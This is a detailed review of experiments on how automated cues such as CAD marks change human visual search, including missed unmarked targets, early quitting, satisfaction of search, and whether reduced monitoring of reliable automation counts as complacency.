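Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, give an account that could explain how someone can look over the same area and miss more of what is in it. The account concerns "looked but failed to see" errors, in which people overlook something clearly visible, such as a typo or a cyclist at a junction. These errors are common even in easy tasks. People who search for a clearly visible T among Ls typically say it is absent on 5 to 10% of the trials when it is present.

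In this account, people don't process everything inside the useful field of view. Wolfe and colleagues give the example of a useful field that holds about 17 letters. A fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, and few researchers would say people process more than 40 to 50 letters a second, which allows 8 to 12 letters per fixation. At the more plausible rate of 20 a second, people process only four or five. The rest go unidentified, even though they are close enough to recognise. People still feel that they saw everything, because the visual system gives them a general impression of the whole scene.

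When something distinguishes the letters, people don't choose which ones to process at random. A person looking for a red T attends to red letters and mostly ignores black ones. An automated mark could likewise make marked letters more likely to be among the few that people process. That would fit the first CAD experiment, where coverage hardly changed but people more often failed to fixate unmarked Ts. Wolfe and colleagues didn't test their account with automated cues, so this remains an inference.

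They call the harmful side of this guidance "misguidance", and illustrate it with an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. Wu and Wolfe report that these 20 fixated the gorilla for 329 milliseconds on average, so most of their misses look like recognition errors rather than search errors. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white things, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black. Similarly, a person looking for something tank-shaped may not notice a device beside a cued tank, even if the device stands out from the background.

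People can also select an object and give up on it too soon. In one of the experiments behind the account, observers searched for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in three categories, such as fruit. When the specific objects were much more common, observers missed the category targets at seven times the rate. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason why people would select a lemon less often than a shoe, but recognising a lemon as fruit takes longer than recognising a memorised shoe. They suggest that people allow each object a limited time, and that frequent, quickly recognised targets shorten that limit.

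Cues may do something similar. If a system marks most targets and people can confirm the marked ones quickly, they may get used to deciding quickly and stop examining an unmarked target before they have identified it. They would then miss it even though they had looked at it and had not ended the whole search early.

Search habits seem to persist after a display changes. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025), 25 people looked for a circle among rings with tiny gaps. They missed it 37% of the time over 32 difficult trials. On the next trial the gaps were much larger, which made the circle easy to spot, but 36% of people still missed it. On later easy trials the miss rate fell to 5%. People who have learned to search with good cues may be similarly slow to adjust the first time the system leaves a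 target unmarked.

### Do marks direct attention or improve processing?

A mark might help by bringing people's eyes to an object they would have skipped, or by helping them recognise it once they get there. Only the first of these is a change in where people search. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025), in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, separated the two by marking everything. The same researchers give their results in more detail in Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), *Errors in visual search: How can we reduce them?*

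In each of two experiments, 20 students searched displays of 24 letters on a noisy background and reported whether one of the letters was a T. Some displays had a yellow box around every letter, which showed where the letters were but not which one might be the T. Each display appeared twice, and many had the boxes only one of those times, so the researchers could compare how people searched the same display with and without them.

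The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. Li and colleagues measured how close the nearest fixation came to the T. They didn't use a fixed distance to decide whether someone had looked at it, because a person might recognise a dark T from two degrees away but need to look much closer at a faint one. When people missed a faint T, they had usually not looked near it if there were no boxes, but usually had if there were, so the remaining misses with boxes were mostly recognition errors.

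The Ls showed the same pattern, and they are better evidence because finding the target can't have caused anyone to look at them. Without boxes, people's fixations fell further from the faintest Ls than from slightly darker ones, as if people hadn't noticed the faintest ones. With boxes, this difference disappeared.

Fixations were also shorter when there were boxes, which suggests that the boxes made letters somewhat easier to process. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to people looking directly at the letters, which makes them easier to recognise. *The footprints of visual attention during search*, an earlier study of spatial cues, similarly notes that a model can often predict how much a cue helps by assuming that people use the information at cued places and ignore the rest, with no change in the quality of processing.

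Every letter in the boxed displays was marked, so these experiments don't measure what happens to an uncued target. But they do show that faint targets that people tend to skip depend most on a mark. This fits the contrast between the two CAD experiments, where people did worse on unmarked Ts when letters were hard to find, but not reliably when they were easy to find.

Looking again may not rescue these faint targets. In Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), *Errors in visual search: Are they stochastic or deterministic?*, people also saw each display twice, and the researchers compared the misses. Let P1 and P2 be the shares of targets that a person misses on the first and second viewing, and P12 the share missed both times. If misses are pure chance, then

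P12 = P1 × P2

If a person always misses the same targets, the probability of missing a target both times (P12) equals the probability of missing it the first time (P1). Someone who misses 20% of the targets each time would then miss 20% of them twice, compared with 4% if the misses were independent.

When the letters were clearly visible, misses were close to random. When some were faint, many misses were repeatable, meaning that the same person tended to overlook the same T again. Boxes around every letter mainly reduced these repeatable misses, although they slowed the search. A yellow dot that jumped around the display and a window that spiralled outwards from the centre didn't improve performance, apparently because people needed to know where the faint letters were, not just to keep their attention moving.

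### Rare threats, useful cues and useless ones

The T search is static, and the observers knew exactly what they were looking for. In the Flinders thesis, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, David Nicoll used a task closer to guard duty. Participants played a video game that simulated military overwatch and clicked on any threat they saw. The game could cue the frequent kinds of threat, but it never cued one rare kind.

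In the first experiment, every participant played with and without cues, and the rare threat appeared repeatedly. The cues marked only frequent threats and were always right. They improved performance on those threats and changed how much attention people gave to the marked characters. There was a trend toward missing more of the rare threats with cues, but it wasn't reliable. The second CAD experiment also found a change in where people looked without a reliable increase in misses.

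In the second experiment, each participant saw the rare threat only once. One group had no cues, another had informative cues and a third had uninformative ones. Both groups with cues missed the rare threat more often than the group without cues. In the first experiment, seeing the rare threat more than once may have taught people to watch for it and so protected them from this effect.

Nicoll describes these misses as inattentional blindness, but they don't clearly fit the stricter definition in Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Under that definition, the object must be entirely unexpected and people must be able to do their main task without detecting it. Nicoll's participants were told to click on any threat, so the rare threat was part of their task. The explosives in Warden's experiments and the nuclear device in the 1998 experiment fit even less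 well, because participants knew they might appear. Hults and colleagues would call such tasks divided attention.

People who score well on tests of attention control tend to be better at dividing their attention, but Hults and colleagues report that these scores barely predict who will notice an unexpected object. An employer might therefore be able to use such tests to select people who are good at finding rare uncued threats, but probably not to identify those who would notice something nobody had told them about.

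People have no reason to follow an uninformative cue, so clutter is a likelier cause of misses than tunnelling in the group given that cue. But an informative cue also adds clutter, and both kinds of cue increased misses, so the miss rates in the second experiment don't distinguish between clutter and tunnelling. The two groups distributed their attention differently, which suggests they missed the rare threat for different reasons.

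Nicoll then repeated the experiment in virtual reality, keeping the task as similar as practical. Informative cues had much the same effect as before, but the results with uninformative cues were closer to those of the group with no cues. If clutter fully explained the effect, the two kinds of cue should still have produced similar results. The difference supports Nicoll's distinction between tunnelling and clutter, and agrees with Yeh and Wickens's finding that less reliable cues drew less attention away from an unexpected target.

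The evidence about clutter is weaker. It rests on a difference between two experiments with different displays, and each participant had only one opportunity to notice the rare threat. The groups were modest in size, so the difference could be due to chance. Virtual reality might also have changed how much the useless cues got in the way.

Nicoll tracked eye movements in all three experiments and also recorded brain activity in the last two. DST (2019), the Australian defence research organisation that partnered on the project, wrote in a project summary that the recordings were added because people may look at an event without seeing it. The recordings measured steady-state visually evoked potentials, which are brain responses to an object flickering at a fixed rate. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response at the same rate, and it generally becomes stronger when the person attends to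 the object.

The response depends on both where people look and their covert attention, so researchers have to compare it with the eye-tracking record to isolate covert attention. If the response to an uncued character weakens when a cue appears elsewhere, but gaze stays just as close to that character, the person has probably withdrawn attention without looking away, which an eye tracker alone would not detect.

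## Why does a cue make people stop searching sooner?

A person searching for something that may not be there has to decide when to give up. Early quitting means giving up sooner than one would have without the cue or whatever else prompted it. The usual evidence is that people take less time to declare a target absent and miss more targets. Researchers mostly measure the time on trials with no target, because on other trials the search usually ends when the person finds something. They need both results because people who stop sooner without missing more have just become more efficient, and early quitting can't explain extra misses by people who don't stop sooner, like the observers with simulated CAD.

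A cue could make people stop searching sooner in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions. The mark may capture attention because it is conspicuous, and disrupt the search. People may learn that the cues are usually right, and put less effort into searching the unmarked areas. Or the cue may lead them quickly to a real target, and finding one target may make them feel that the search is done.

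| Cause of early quitting | Does cue reliability matter? | What happens in displays with no mark? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture by a conspicuous mark | No | People search as usual |
| Learned reliance on cues | Yes | People may search less here too |
| Finding a first target | Only because reliable cues lead to more finds | People stop early whenever they find a target unaided |

### Quitting early because of an irrelevant object

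Moher (2020), in *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search*, used an object that people had no reason to rely on, because it was never the target. Participants looked for a vertical blue bar among blue bars tilted 30 degrees and answered "present" or "absent". On half of the trials, one of the tilted bars was large and red and appeared a tenth of a second after the others.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, the red bar raised the miss rate from 8.8% to 12.6% and cut the average time to answer "absent" from 1,451 to 1,380 milliseconds. When people did find the target, the red bar made them slower, as distractions usually do. People again quit early in an experiment where only 20% of displays held a target, and in another with different objects.

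Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, repeated the task with an eye tracker and found that people avoided looking at the red bar but still quit early. In displays with no target, they fixated the red bar on 16% of trials, compared with 46% for an ordinary bar picked at random. They missed 6.5% of targets rather than 4.2%, and they missed 5.8% even on trials when they never fixated the red bar. This suggests that the red bar doesn't cause early quitting by drawing people's eyes away from the rest of the display.

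People made fewer eye movements partly because they skipped the red bar, which was harmless since it couldn't be the target. But they also looked less often at the gaps between bars, where they might have seen several bars at once. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that ignoring the red bar uses up working memory that people need to guide the search. This is still a guess, because they didn't measure the load on memory.

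Whether people quit early also depends on what the conspicuous object looks like. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025), in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, found that people quit early, as usual, when the conspicuous object, a large bar, was tilted like the other non-targets. When it was vertical like the target, people took longer to answer "absent", and in one of two experiments they also missed fewer targets. Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target turns early quitting*, found that a conspicuous object delayed quitting when it shared a feature with the target.

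Becker and colleagues explain this with a drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary for "present" or a boundary for "absent". In their simulation each boundary is 100 units from the starting point. Inspecting ordinary non-targets moves the total towards "absent" by an average of 2 units every 25 milliseconds. Leaving out the noise,

time to answer "absent" = 25 × (100 − b) / 2 milliseconds

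where b is a head start from the conspicuous object. With no head start the answer takes 1,250 milliseconds. A head start of 6 units saves 75 milliseconds, close to the 71 that Moher found. An object that looks like the target makes b negative, so the search takes longer. On this account people don't settle for less evidence than before. They just get an early push towards one answer.

This makes it risky to generalise from red bars to automated cues. Software marks things because they resemble targets, so a misplaced cue will often mark the kind of object that delayed quitting in these experiments.

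### Reliable cues and unreliable ones

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested marks that people had a reason to use. They analyzed data from 163 people, nearly all of whom took part online. Each display had twelve letters behind cloudy noise that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram, and a third of the 300 displays contained a T among the Ls.

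One group saw no cues. In the other two, every display with a T also had a red circle, which was on the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Half of the displays without a T had a circle around an L. Participants were told that circles would sometimes mark the target but not how often, and there was no feedback after the practice trials. All three groups saw the same images apart from the circles.

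| | Reliable cues (75%) | Unreliable cues (25%) | No cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers when the circle was on the T | 89% | 84% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the circle was on an L and a T was elsewhere | 42% | 62% | 63% |
| Time to answer "absent" with a circle on an L | 3,282 ms | 4,511 ms | 4,448 ms |
| Time to answer "absent" with no circle | 3,534 ms | 4,427 ms | 4,379 ms |

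(The last column gives the no-cue group's results for comparison; its accuracy figure covers all displays with a T.)

The reliable cues helped overall, raising the hit rate from 63% to 78%. But when a reliable cue was misplaced, the hit rate was only 42%. People with reliable cues also gave up about 26% sooner than people with no cues on displays with a circle and no T. If hits fell in proportion to search time, the hit rate would drop from 63% to about 46%, so early quitting could explain most of the fall to 42%. That probably overstates its share, because people presumably find the easier Ts first and so find fewer in the last second of a search than in the first.

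The 42% may also be slightly too high. People pressed a key for only "present" or "absent", so anyone who mistook the circled L for a T got credit for the T they hadn't seen. This can't have happened often, since people in the reliable-cue group wrongly answered "present" on only 4% of the displays that had a circle and no T.

Capture can't explain the difference between the two cue groups, because the circles were equally conspicuous in both. People shown unreliable circles didn't ignore them. They took 2,414 milliseconds to find a circled T, compared with 3,266 for the group with no circles. They seem to have checked the circle early and then searched the rest of the display about as long and as well as the group with no circles.

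If the unreliable circles had captured attention enough to shorten searches as much as Moher's red bar did, the experiment would probably have detected it. The red bar shortened searches by about 5%, which would be roughly 220 milliseconds here, and the experiment detected a difference of 252 milliseconds between displays with and without a circle in the reliable-cue group. In the unreliable-cue group, "absent" answers were 84 milliseconds slower with a circle, a difference that could easily be chance. A thin red circle may simply be less distracting than a thick red bar.

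The remaining explanation is that people learned how far to trust the circles. At the end, Moher and colleagues asked how likely it was that a T was elsewhere when the circle was on an L. The average answer was 23% in the reliable-cue group and 37% in the other group. People were right that a T elsewhere was less likely with the reliable cues, so some reduction in effort may have been sensible.

### What happened when no circle appeared

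Displays with no circle and no T help separate a general change in strategy from a reaction to the mark itself. On these displays, people with reliable cues answered "absent" 845 milliseconds sooner than the no-cue group. With a circle, they answered 1,166 milliseconds sooner, so nearly three-quarters of the reduction in response time occurred even without a circle.

In the drift diffusion model, a circle can't give people a head start on trials where it doesn't appear. People must have changed something for the whole session, most likely by requiring less evidence before answering "absent". The further reduction in search time when a circle did appear could be a head start of the kind that Becker and colleagues describe. If marks are usually right, finding an L at the marked spot feels like strong evidence that there is no T, whereas finding an L under an unreliable mark is weak evidence.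 Becker and colleagues didn't test informative cues, but this would explain why reliability matters both with and without a mark.

This comparison has a serious limit because, in both cue groups, a display without a circle never contained a T. Someone who noticed this could answer "absent" at once, and their fast answers would reflect a correct rule rather than a general drop in effort.

Moher and colleagues argue that people didn't notice that displays without a circle never contained a T. When asked how often a T was present in these displays, the reliable-cue group said 18% and the unreliable-cue group said 27%, though the correct answer was zero. The unreliable-cue group could also have used this rule, but didn't speed up. However, both estimates were below 33%, the share of all displays that contained a T, and the group with the lower estimate also searched faster, so some people may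 have partly learned the rule. The distinction between a general strategy and a reaction to the mark is therefore less certain than the finding that misplaced cues lowered accuracy, which doesn't depend on displays without a circle.

Because of the same design choice, the experiment couldn't measure what happens when a system leaves a target unmarked and marks nothing else. If people with reliable cues search less whenever no mark appears, they should miss more of those targets too. Testing this would require some displays with a T and no circle.

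### Follow-up experiments

In *Early quitting in visual search*, Mbithi, Warren and colleagues (2025) removed the mark before the search began. A red cross appeared for half a second where one of the letters was about to be, and then the letters appeared unmarked. When the cue was misplaced, accuracy was 56% with the cross, 50% with the usual circle and 66% with no cues. The cross lowered accuracy even though it was gone before the search began, which suggests that a mark does not do harm only by staying on the screen and competing for attention. People found 72% of correctly cued targets with the cross and 92% with the circle, so the drop in accuracy may have been smaller with the cross partly because people got less use out of it. Times to answer "absent" were similar for both kinds of cue.

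People also adjust how much they rely on a cue to how often it is right, even when it is usually right. *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing during visual search* (Addleman and Störmer, 2026) reports an experiment that told people the target's probable colour in advance. Correct cues made them 236 milliseconds faster than incorrect ones when the cues were right 75% of the time, and 385 milliseconds faster when they were right 92% of the time. The experiment isn't a direct test of early quitting, because people knew exactly how reliable the cues were and the cues gave a colour rather than a place. But it suggests that the 75% cues in Moher and colleagues' study may understate how strongly people come to rely on a very good system.

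People can also change when they stop searching for other reasons. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, people who had to press three keys to answer "absent" searched longer and missed fewer targets. But not all of the effect seems to be under their control. In *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues (2023) found that stressing speed or accuracy changed the size of the red-bar effect but didn't eliminate it. Moher and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people told to ignore the cues still relied on them a little. Learned reliance probably explains most of the early quitting with useful cues, and capture may add a small amount.

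### When cues don't shorten the search

Russell and Kunar (2012) had found the opposite pattern of search times. According to Moher and colleagues, people in that experiment answered sooner with no cue than when a cue marked a non-target.

Most of the data came from sessions in which only 2% of displays held a target. Moher and colleagues suggest that people learned different odds in those sessions. Search times were similar in a shorter session with more targets, but that session usually came after many of the rare-target trials, and people can be slow to drop learned habits.

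That explanation is incomplete, because at 2% a target is very unlikely whether or not there is a cue. It becomes more convincing if a misplaced cue has two opposite effects on time:

change in search time = time spent checking the marked item − time saved on the rest

A mark can shorten the search considerably when people would otherwise spend more than four seconds on an unmarked display, as in Moher and colleagues' experiment. But when targets are so rare that people already give up quickly, checking the mark adds more time than it saves. If this is right, the mark should shorten the search in Russell and Kunar's task when new participants see frequent targets from the start, but nobody seems to have tested this.

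Drew and colleagues found no difference in total time with simulated CAD. This may be because some of their displays had several marks, and each mark took time to check. People could have spent less time on unmarked letters without changing the total.

Something like this happens when radiologists read CT scans. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, describe a study by Berbaum and colleagues in which half of the scans had an added, conspicuous nodule. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the other slices. Total time didn't differ reliably, so anyone who measured only that would have concluded that nobody stopped early. The same may have happened in the CAD experiment, but total times would also have been equal if nobody had cut their search short.

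### Finding one target and missing the next

So far the cue has marked a non-target. When it marks a real target, people may stop searching because they have found something. In the 1960s radiologists used the term "satisfaction of search" for missing a second target after finding a first, on the theory that a reader who has found something is satisfied and stops looking. Psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

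The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* covers two other explanations for missed second targets, neither of which requires people to stop searching early. The first is that finding a target primes people to look for more of the same. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second targets when the two were identical, although they still missed some. The second is that the first target takes up attention and memory. People are more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first, and they miss fewer if the first disappears once they have found it.

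Hollingworth and colleagues give the best recent evidence that stopping early matters too. Sixty people searched photographs of forests for faint faces, clicking on each one they found, until they decided to stop. A scene could contain a face that was easy to spot, one that was hard to spot, both or neither. People found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the scene also had an easy face.

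The comparison is good because the hard face and its surroundings were identical in both cases. Using the same hard face matters because repeated misses come mainly from the faint target rather than the display as a whole (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 2026).

Hollingworth and colleagues measured how long people searched before stopping, excluding the time they spent reporting faces. People who missed a hard face searched for 16.5 seconds when it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds when they had found an easy face in the same scene. People who generally kept searching longer after finding a first face also missed fewer hard faces. Eighteen radiologists showed a similar pattern on the same task, finding 68.5% of hard faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an easy face.

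Stopping sooner after a find may have been partly reasonable. Each of the sixty people saw 36 scenes with an easy face, 12 of which also had a hard one, and 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 of which had a hard one. The chance of a hard face was therefore one in three when there was an easy face and one in two when there wasn't. Nobody told participants these odds, but they may have partly learned them. *Expectations Influence Visual Search* (Hartzell, 2017) found that people who had learned to expect no second target searched for less time and missed more second targets, so stopping sooner after a find looks a lot like the learned reliance on cues.

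Subsequent search misses, where people miss a second target after finding a first, apply to uncued second targets like Warden's landmine beside the log. People would miss some of those without any cue, just because they found the log first, and a cue adds to these misses only by making people find the log first more often. Subsequent search misses can't explain the 42% accuracy with misplaced cues, because the people who answered "absent" hadn't found anything. They also can't explain misses when the system marks nothing.

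After correcting for which face people found first, Hollingworth and colleagues estimate that finding the easy face lowered detection of the hard one by about 9 percentage points, and by about 19 for the radiologists. If a cue raised the share of displays in which a person finds the marked target first from 40% to 90%, a 50-point increase, a rough calculation is that detection of the unmarked target would fall by half of those amounts, or about 5 to 10 points.

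That is a quarter to a half of the 19-point drop in the 1998 experiment with the nuclear device, where the first report also ended the search. The review describes a study in which CAD marks did not change subsequent search misses on radiographs, though it cites another study as a possible exception.

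## How much attention do unmarked areas deserve?

Parasuraman and colleagues claim that people attend to uncued areas less than they should. Testing this requires a standard for how much attention is enough. Most of the experiments use unaided search for comparison, but it is a poor standard because a good cue is a reason to search the rest of the display less.

### Can a missed target prove complacency?

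Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, raised this problem in 2000 about complacency research in general. Much of that research gave participants an automated system that rarely failed, and counted them as complacent if they overlooked its failures. Moray and Inagaki objected that even an ideal operator would overlook some failures. Someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so it makes sense to look only occasionally at one that rarely fails.

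An operator who looks every twenty seconds will miss about half of the failures that last ten seconds. A researcher who calls this complacency has to show that the operator should look more often. That depends on how often the system fails, how much a missed failure matters and what else the operator could be looking at. Moray called monitoring "eutactic" when people look about as often as they should, complacent when they look less often and sceptical when they look more often.

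Moray and Inagaki also thought the word complacency puts the blame on the operator. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) kept the concept of complacency. Their criteria answer much of the objection in principle, because they require monitoring below some standard or optimal rate, not just a miss. But researchers can apply the criteria only where they can work out the optimal rate. Parasuraman and Manzey also trace complacency to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, so calling someone complacent doesn't necessarily blame them.

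### Senders's dials

Moray and Inagaki suggested taking the optimal rate from the sampling theorem, a result in signal processing. If the fastest component of a signal repeats W times a second (its bandwidth), regular samples capture the whole signal as long as there are enough of them:

looks needed per second = 2W

A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 therefore needs a look about every 1.6 seconds, and one with a bandwidth of 0.08 about every 6 seconds.

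In the 1960s John Senders tested whether people look at dials in this way. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the experiments. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, which is close to the rate the theorem requires. But when five high-school students watched six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theorem requires, which is sceptical by this standard, and at the fastest about half as often as it requires, which is complacent.

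Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and an eye tracker, and their results closely matched those of Senders. The students had practised for only 20 seconds, with a single dial, although Senders had thought that people need long training to learn how fast each pointer moves. The students seem to have relied mostly on what the pointers were doing at the time. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look at fast-moving pointers.

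People who check dials this way don't follow a fixed schedule, so a fixed rate for each dial is a crude standard. Someone who has just seen a pointer far from the limit can safely leave it unchecked for longer. The students also pressed the key within half a second of only about half of the crossings. Although their attention broadly followed the changes in the dials, they still missed a lot, which supports Moray and Inagaki's point about misses.

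The theorem is even less suitable for most cueing tasks. An X-ray of a bag doesn't change while the screener looks at it, so the theorem gives no reason to look twice or guidance on how long the first look should last. It also ignores how serious a miss would be. Carbonell's 1966 model takes this into account. The operator looks next at the instrument with the highest risk, which combines how serious it would be to exceed a limit with a probability that grows the longer the operator looks elsewhere.

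### An optimum depends on how misses are priced

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out an optimal sampling rate for a flight simulation that complacency researchers often use. Participants kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in two tanks, and watched four engine gauges. Automation corrected most gauge faults. Of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, the more reliable version left two for the participant to correct and the less reliable version left seven.

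People with the more reliable automation found the smallest share of the remaining faults, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the gauges less. To find out whether they looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson had people do a single task while a metronome paced their looks, and measured how performance changed with the pace. They then calculated how to divide one look per second among the three tasks so as to minimise

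total cost = share of faults missed + share of time off target + share of time with fuel out of range

The gauges deserved a look about every 4.3 seconds with the more reliable automation and every 4.4 seconds with the less reliable. Faults arrived at random and lasted ten seconds, so catching 90% of them takes about as many looks whether there are two or seven.

By this standard, the people with reliable automation looked too little at first, but their looking improved over the later blocks. Bagheri and Jamieson had expected complacency to grow with experience of a reliable system, so they doubt that complacency explains the poor performance. The share of faults these people detected stayed low even as their looking improved, so a researcher who counted only misses wouldn't have noticed the change.

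The two optimal rates are nearly equal largely because the model gives the same penalty for missing every fault whether there are two or seven. If each missed fault carried a fixed penalty instead, the gauges would matter less when only two faults were left to find, and the optimal rate would be lower. It might not be much lower, because the model allowed enough looks to do all three tasks almost perfectly. So Moray and Inagaki's ideal operator looks less often at reliable automation only under some ways of penalizing misses, and which way is right can't be determined from eye movements.

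### Where people look and where they should

A model of attention by Wickens and colleagues helps to separate good reasons for looking somewhere from bad ones. It is called SEEV, after its four terms. Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is how far the eyes or head must move to see it. Expectancy is how likely or frequent the person thinks events there are, and value is how much it matters to notice them. In its simple form, with a weight on each term,

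tendency to look = salience − effort + expectancy + value

All four terms describe where people look, but where they should look depends mainly on expectancy and value, because brightness doesn't make a flashing light more important. Effort also matters if a long eye movement takes time away from another task.

The dial experiment showed that effort can draw people's attention away from what the task needs. With the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second and the slowest 0.13 times. With the fast dials at the edges, the rates were 0.43 and 0.25. Only the distances between the dials had changed, as the bandwidths were the same in both layouts. Eisma and colleagues warn that the terms are hard to separate in practice, since a fast pointer also stands out more and people may assume that it matters more.

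A cue changes several of these terms. It makes one place salient and easy to find, which doesn't justify neglecting the others. But if the cue is usually right, a target of the same kind is also less likely to be somewhere else, so it makes sense to search less there. A fair standard has to allow for this lower probability.

### How likely is a target elsewhere?

Moher and colleagues' experiment with red circles gives enough information to calculate those odds. A third of the 300 displays contained a T. After a person looks inside the circle and finds an L, the remaining possible displays divide as follows.

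| | Reliable cues | Unreliable cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle on an L, T elsewhere | 25 | 75 |
| Circle on an L, no T | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a T elsewhere | 25/125 = 20% | 75/175 = 43% |

Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, leads to the same figures. For the reliable cues,

P(T elsewhere, given a circle on an L) = (1/3 × 0.25) / (1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.20

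The correct answers are 20% and 43%, because a person who has found an L in the circle can rule out the displays where the circle was on the T. Moher and colleagues instead give 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all the displays with a circle, including those where it was on the T. Participants' estimates of 23% and 37% were fairly close to the correct answers.

Without any cue, the chance of a T was 33%. A misplaced reliable cue therefore gave people good reason to search less than the group without cues, and a misplaced unreliable cue gave them reason to search more.

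How much less is harder to say. A sensible person goes on searching as long as

p × f × V > c

where p is the chance that a target is still there, f is the chance of finding it in the next second if it is, V is the value of finding it and c is the cost of a second. As the search goes on without success, p falls, and eventually another second isn't worth it. Someone who starts with a lower p should reach that point sooner.

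If f, V and c are the same for everyone, people should all stop at the same value of p, so their "absent" answers should be wrong equally often. The group without cues missed 37 of the 100 Ts. If they wrongly reported a T in about 4% of the other displays, which fits their d-prime, about 16% of their "absent" answers were wrong. For displays with a circle on an L, the same calculation gives about 13% with reliable cues and 23% with unreliable ones.

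So although the people with reliable cues found only 42% of the Ts elsewhere, their "absent" answers were slightly less likely to be wrong than those of people without cues. By this standard, they didn't stop searching too soon. The people with unreliable cues did stop too soon, because a T elsewhere was more likely than usual and they searched no longer than the group without cues. Judging by the hit rates would lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

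We can't conclude that the reliable cues did no harm to attention. People who stop early have probably missed some fairly easy Ts, so another second of search would help them more than it would help people who have already searched for longer. And if a missed T stood for a tumour, V would be so large that all three groups stopped too soon. Moher and colleagues point out that a fuller search would have required little except time. But the experiment didn't assign a value to time or to a miss, so it can show that some reduction in search was reasonable, but not how much.

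### Do the cues pay for the misses?

A designer may care less about any one search than about whether people find more targets overall. If r is the share of targets that the system marks,

overall hit rate = r × (hit rate for marked targets) + (1 − r) × (hit rate for unmarked targets)

In the first experiment with simulated CAD, r was 0.75, and the hit rate was 97% for marked Ts and 56% for unmarked Ts. The total hit rate was therefore about 87%, compared with 81% without CAD. It would have been 93% if the marks hadn't affected detection of the unmarked Ts. The marks therefore added about 12 percentage points, but the extra misses among unmarked Ts reduced that gain by about 6.

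Setting the overall hit rate equal to 81% gives the share of targets that the system must mark for its benefits to cover its costs:

97r + 56(1 − r) = 81, so r = 25/41, or about 0.61

This figure is only indicative, because it assumes that people would still find 56% of the unmarked Ts if the system marked fewer Ts. Moher and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be very wrong. With reliable cues, people found 89% of the circled Ts and 42% of the others. If those rates had stayed the same when the circles marked only 25% of the Ts, the overall hit rate would have been 54%, well below the 63% without cues. It was actually 67%, because people with unreliable cues found 62% of the uncircled Ts. People rely less on a poor system, which limits the harm it does. They may rely more on a very good system and find even fewer of the unmarked targets, but there are also fewer of those to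 miss.

The formula also gives every target equal weight. In the CAD experiment, the net gain disappears if an unmarked target matters about twice as much as a marked one (12/6.25 is 1.9). That could easily happen if, for example, a baggage system recognises common weapons but not a new kind of bomb. The formula also leaves out false alarms.

Neither an overall gain nor the gap between 87% and 93% shows whether people gave the unmarked letters enough attention. The system marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, so the odds that an unmarked letter was a T were only 0.25/0.90, or 28%, of what they would have been without the system. Observers therefore had good reason to expect fewer Ts among those letters. They also had to spend time checking the marked ones, so they may have needed a longer search to reach 93%.

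### When is a reduction clearly too large?

These difficulties arise because the cues carry information about the unmarked targets. A stronger test would use a very important type of target that the system never marks and that is equally likely to appear with or without a cue. A cue would then give people no reason to expect the target less, and missing it would be just as serious as without a cue.

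The nuclear device in the 1998 experiment by Yeh and colleagues comes close, because it was a priority target that the display never marked. If devices were as common beside tanks as beside soldiers, a cue on a tank didn't change the odds that a device was present. But any device was close to the routine target, so the cue narrowed down where one could be. People therefore had a reason to look harder around the tank, yet they reported fewer devices there.

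Even so, there is a respectable reason why a sensible person might find fewer devices with a cue. Without one, the person is looking for the tank and the device at the same time, and may come across the device while hunting for the tank. Once the cue has led to the tank, any further search is for the device alone. The next second of search is worth its cost if

- before the person finds the tank: f × (value of tank + p × value of device) > c
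- after the person finds the tank: f × p × value of device > c

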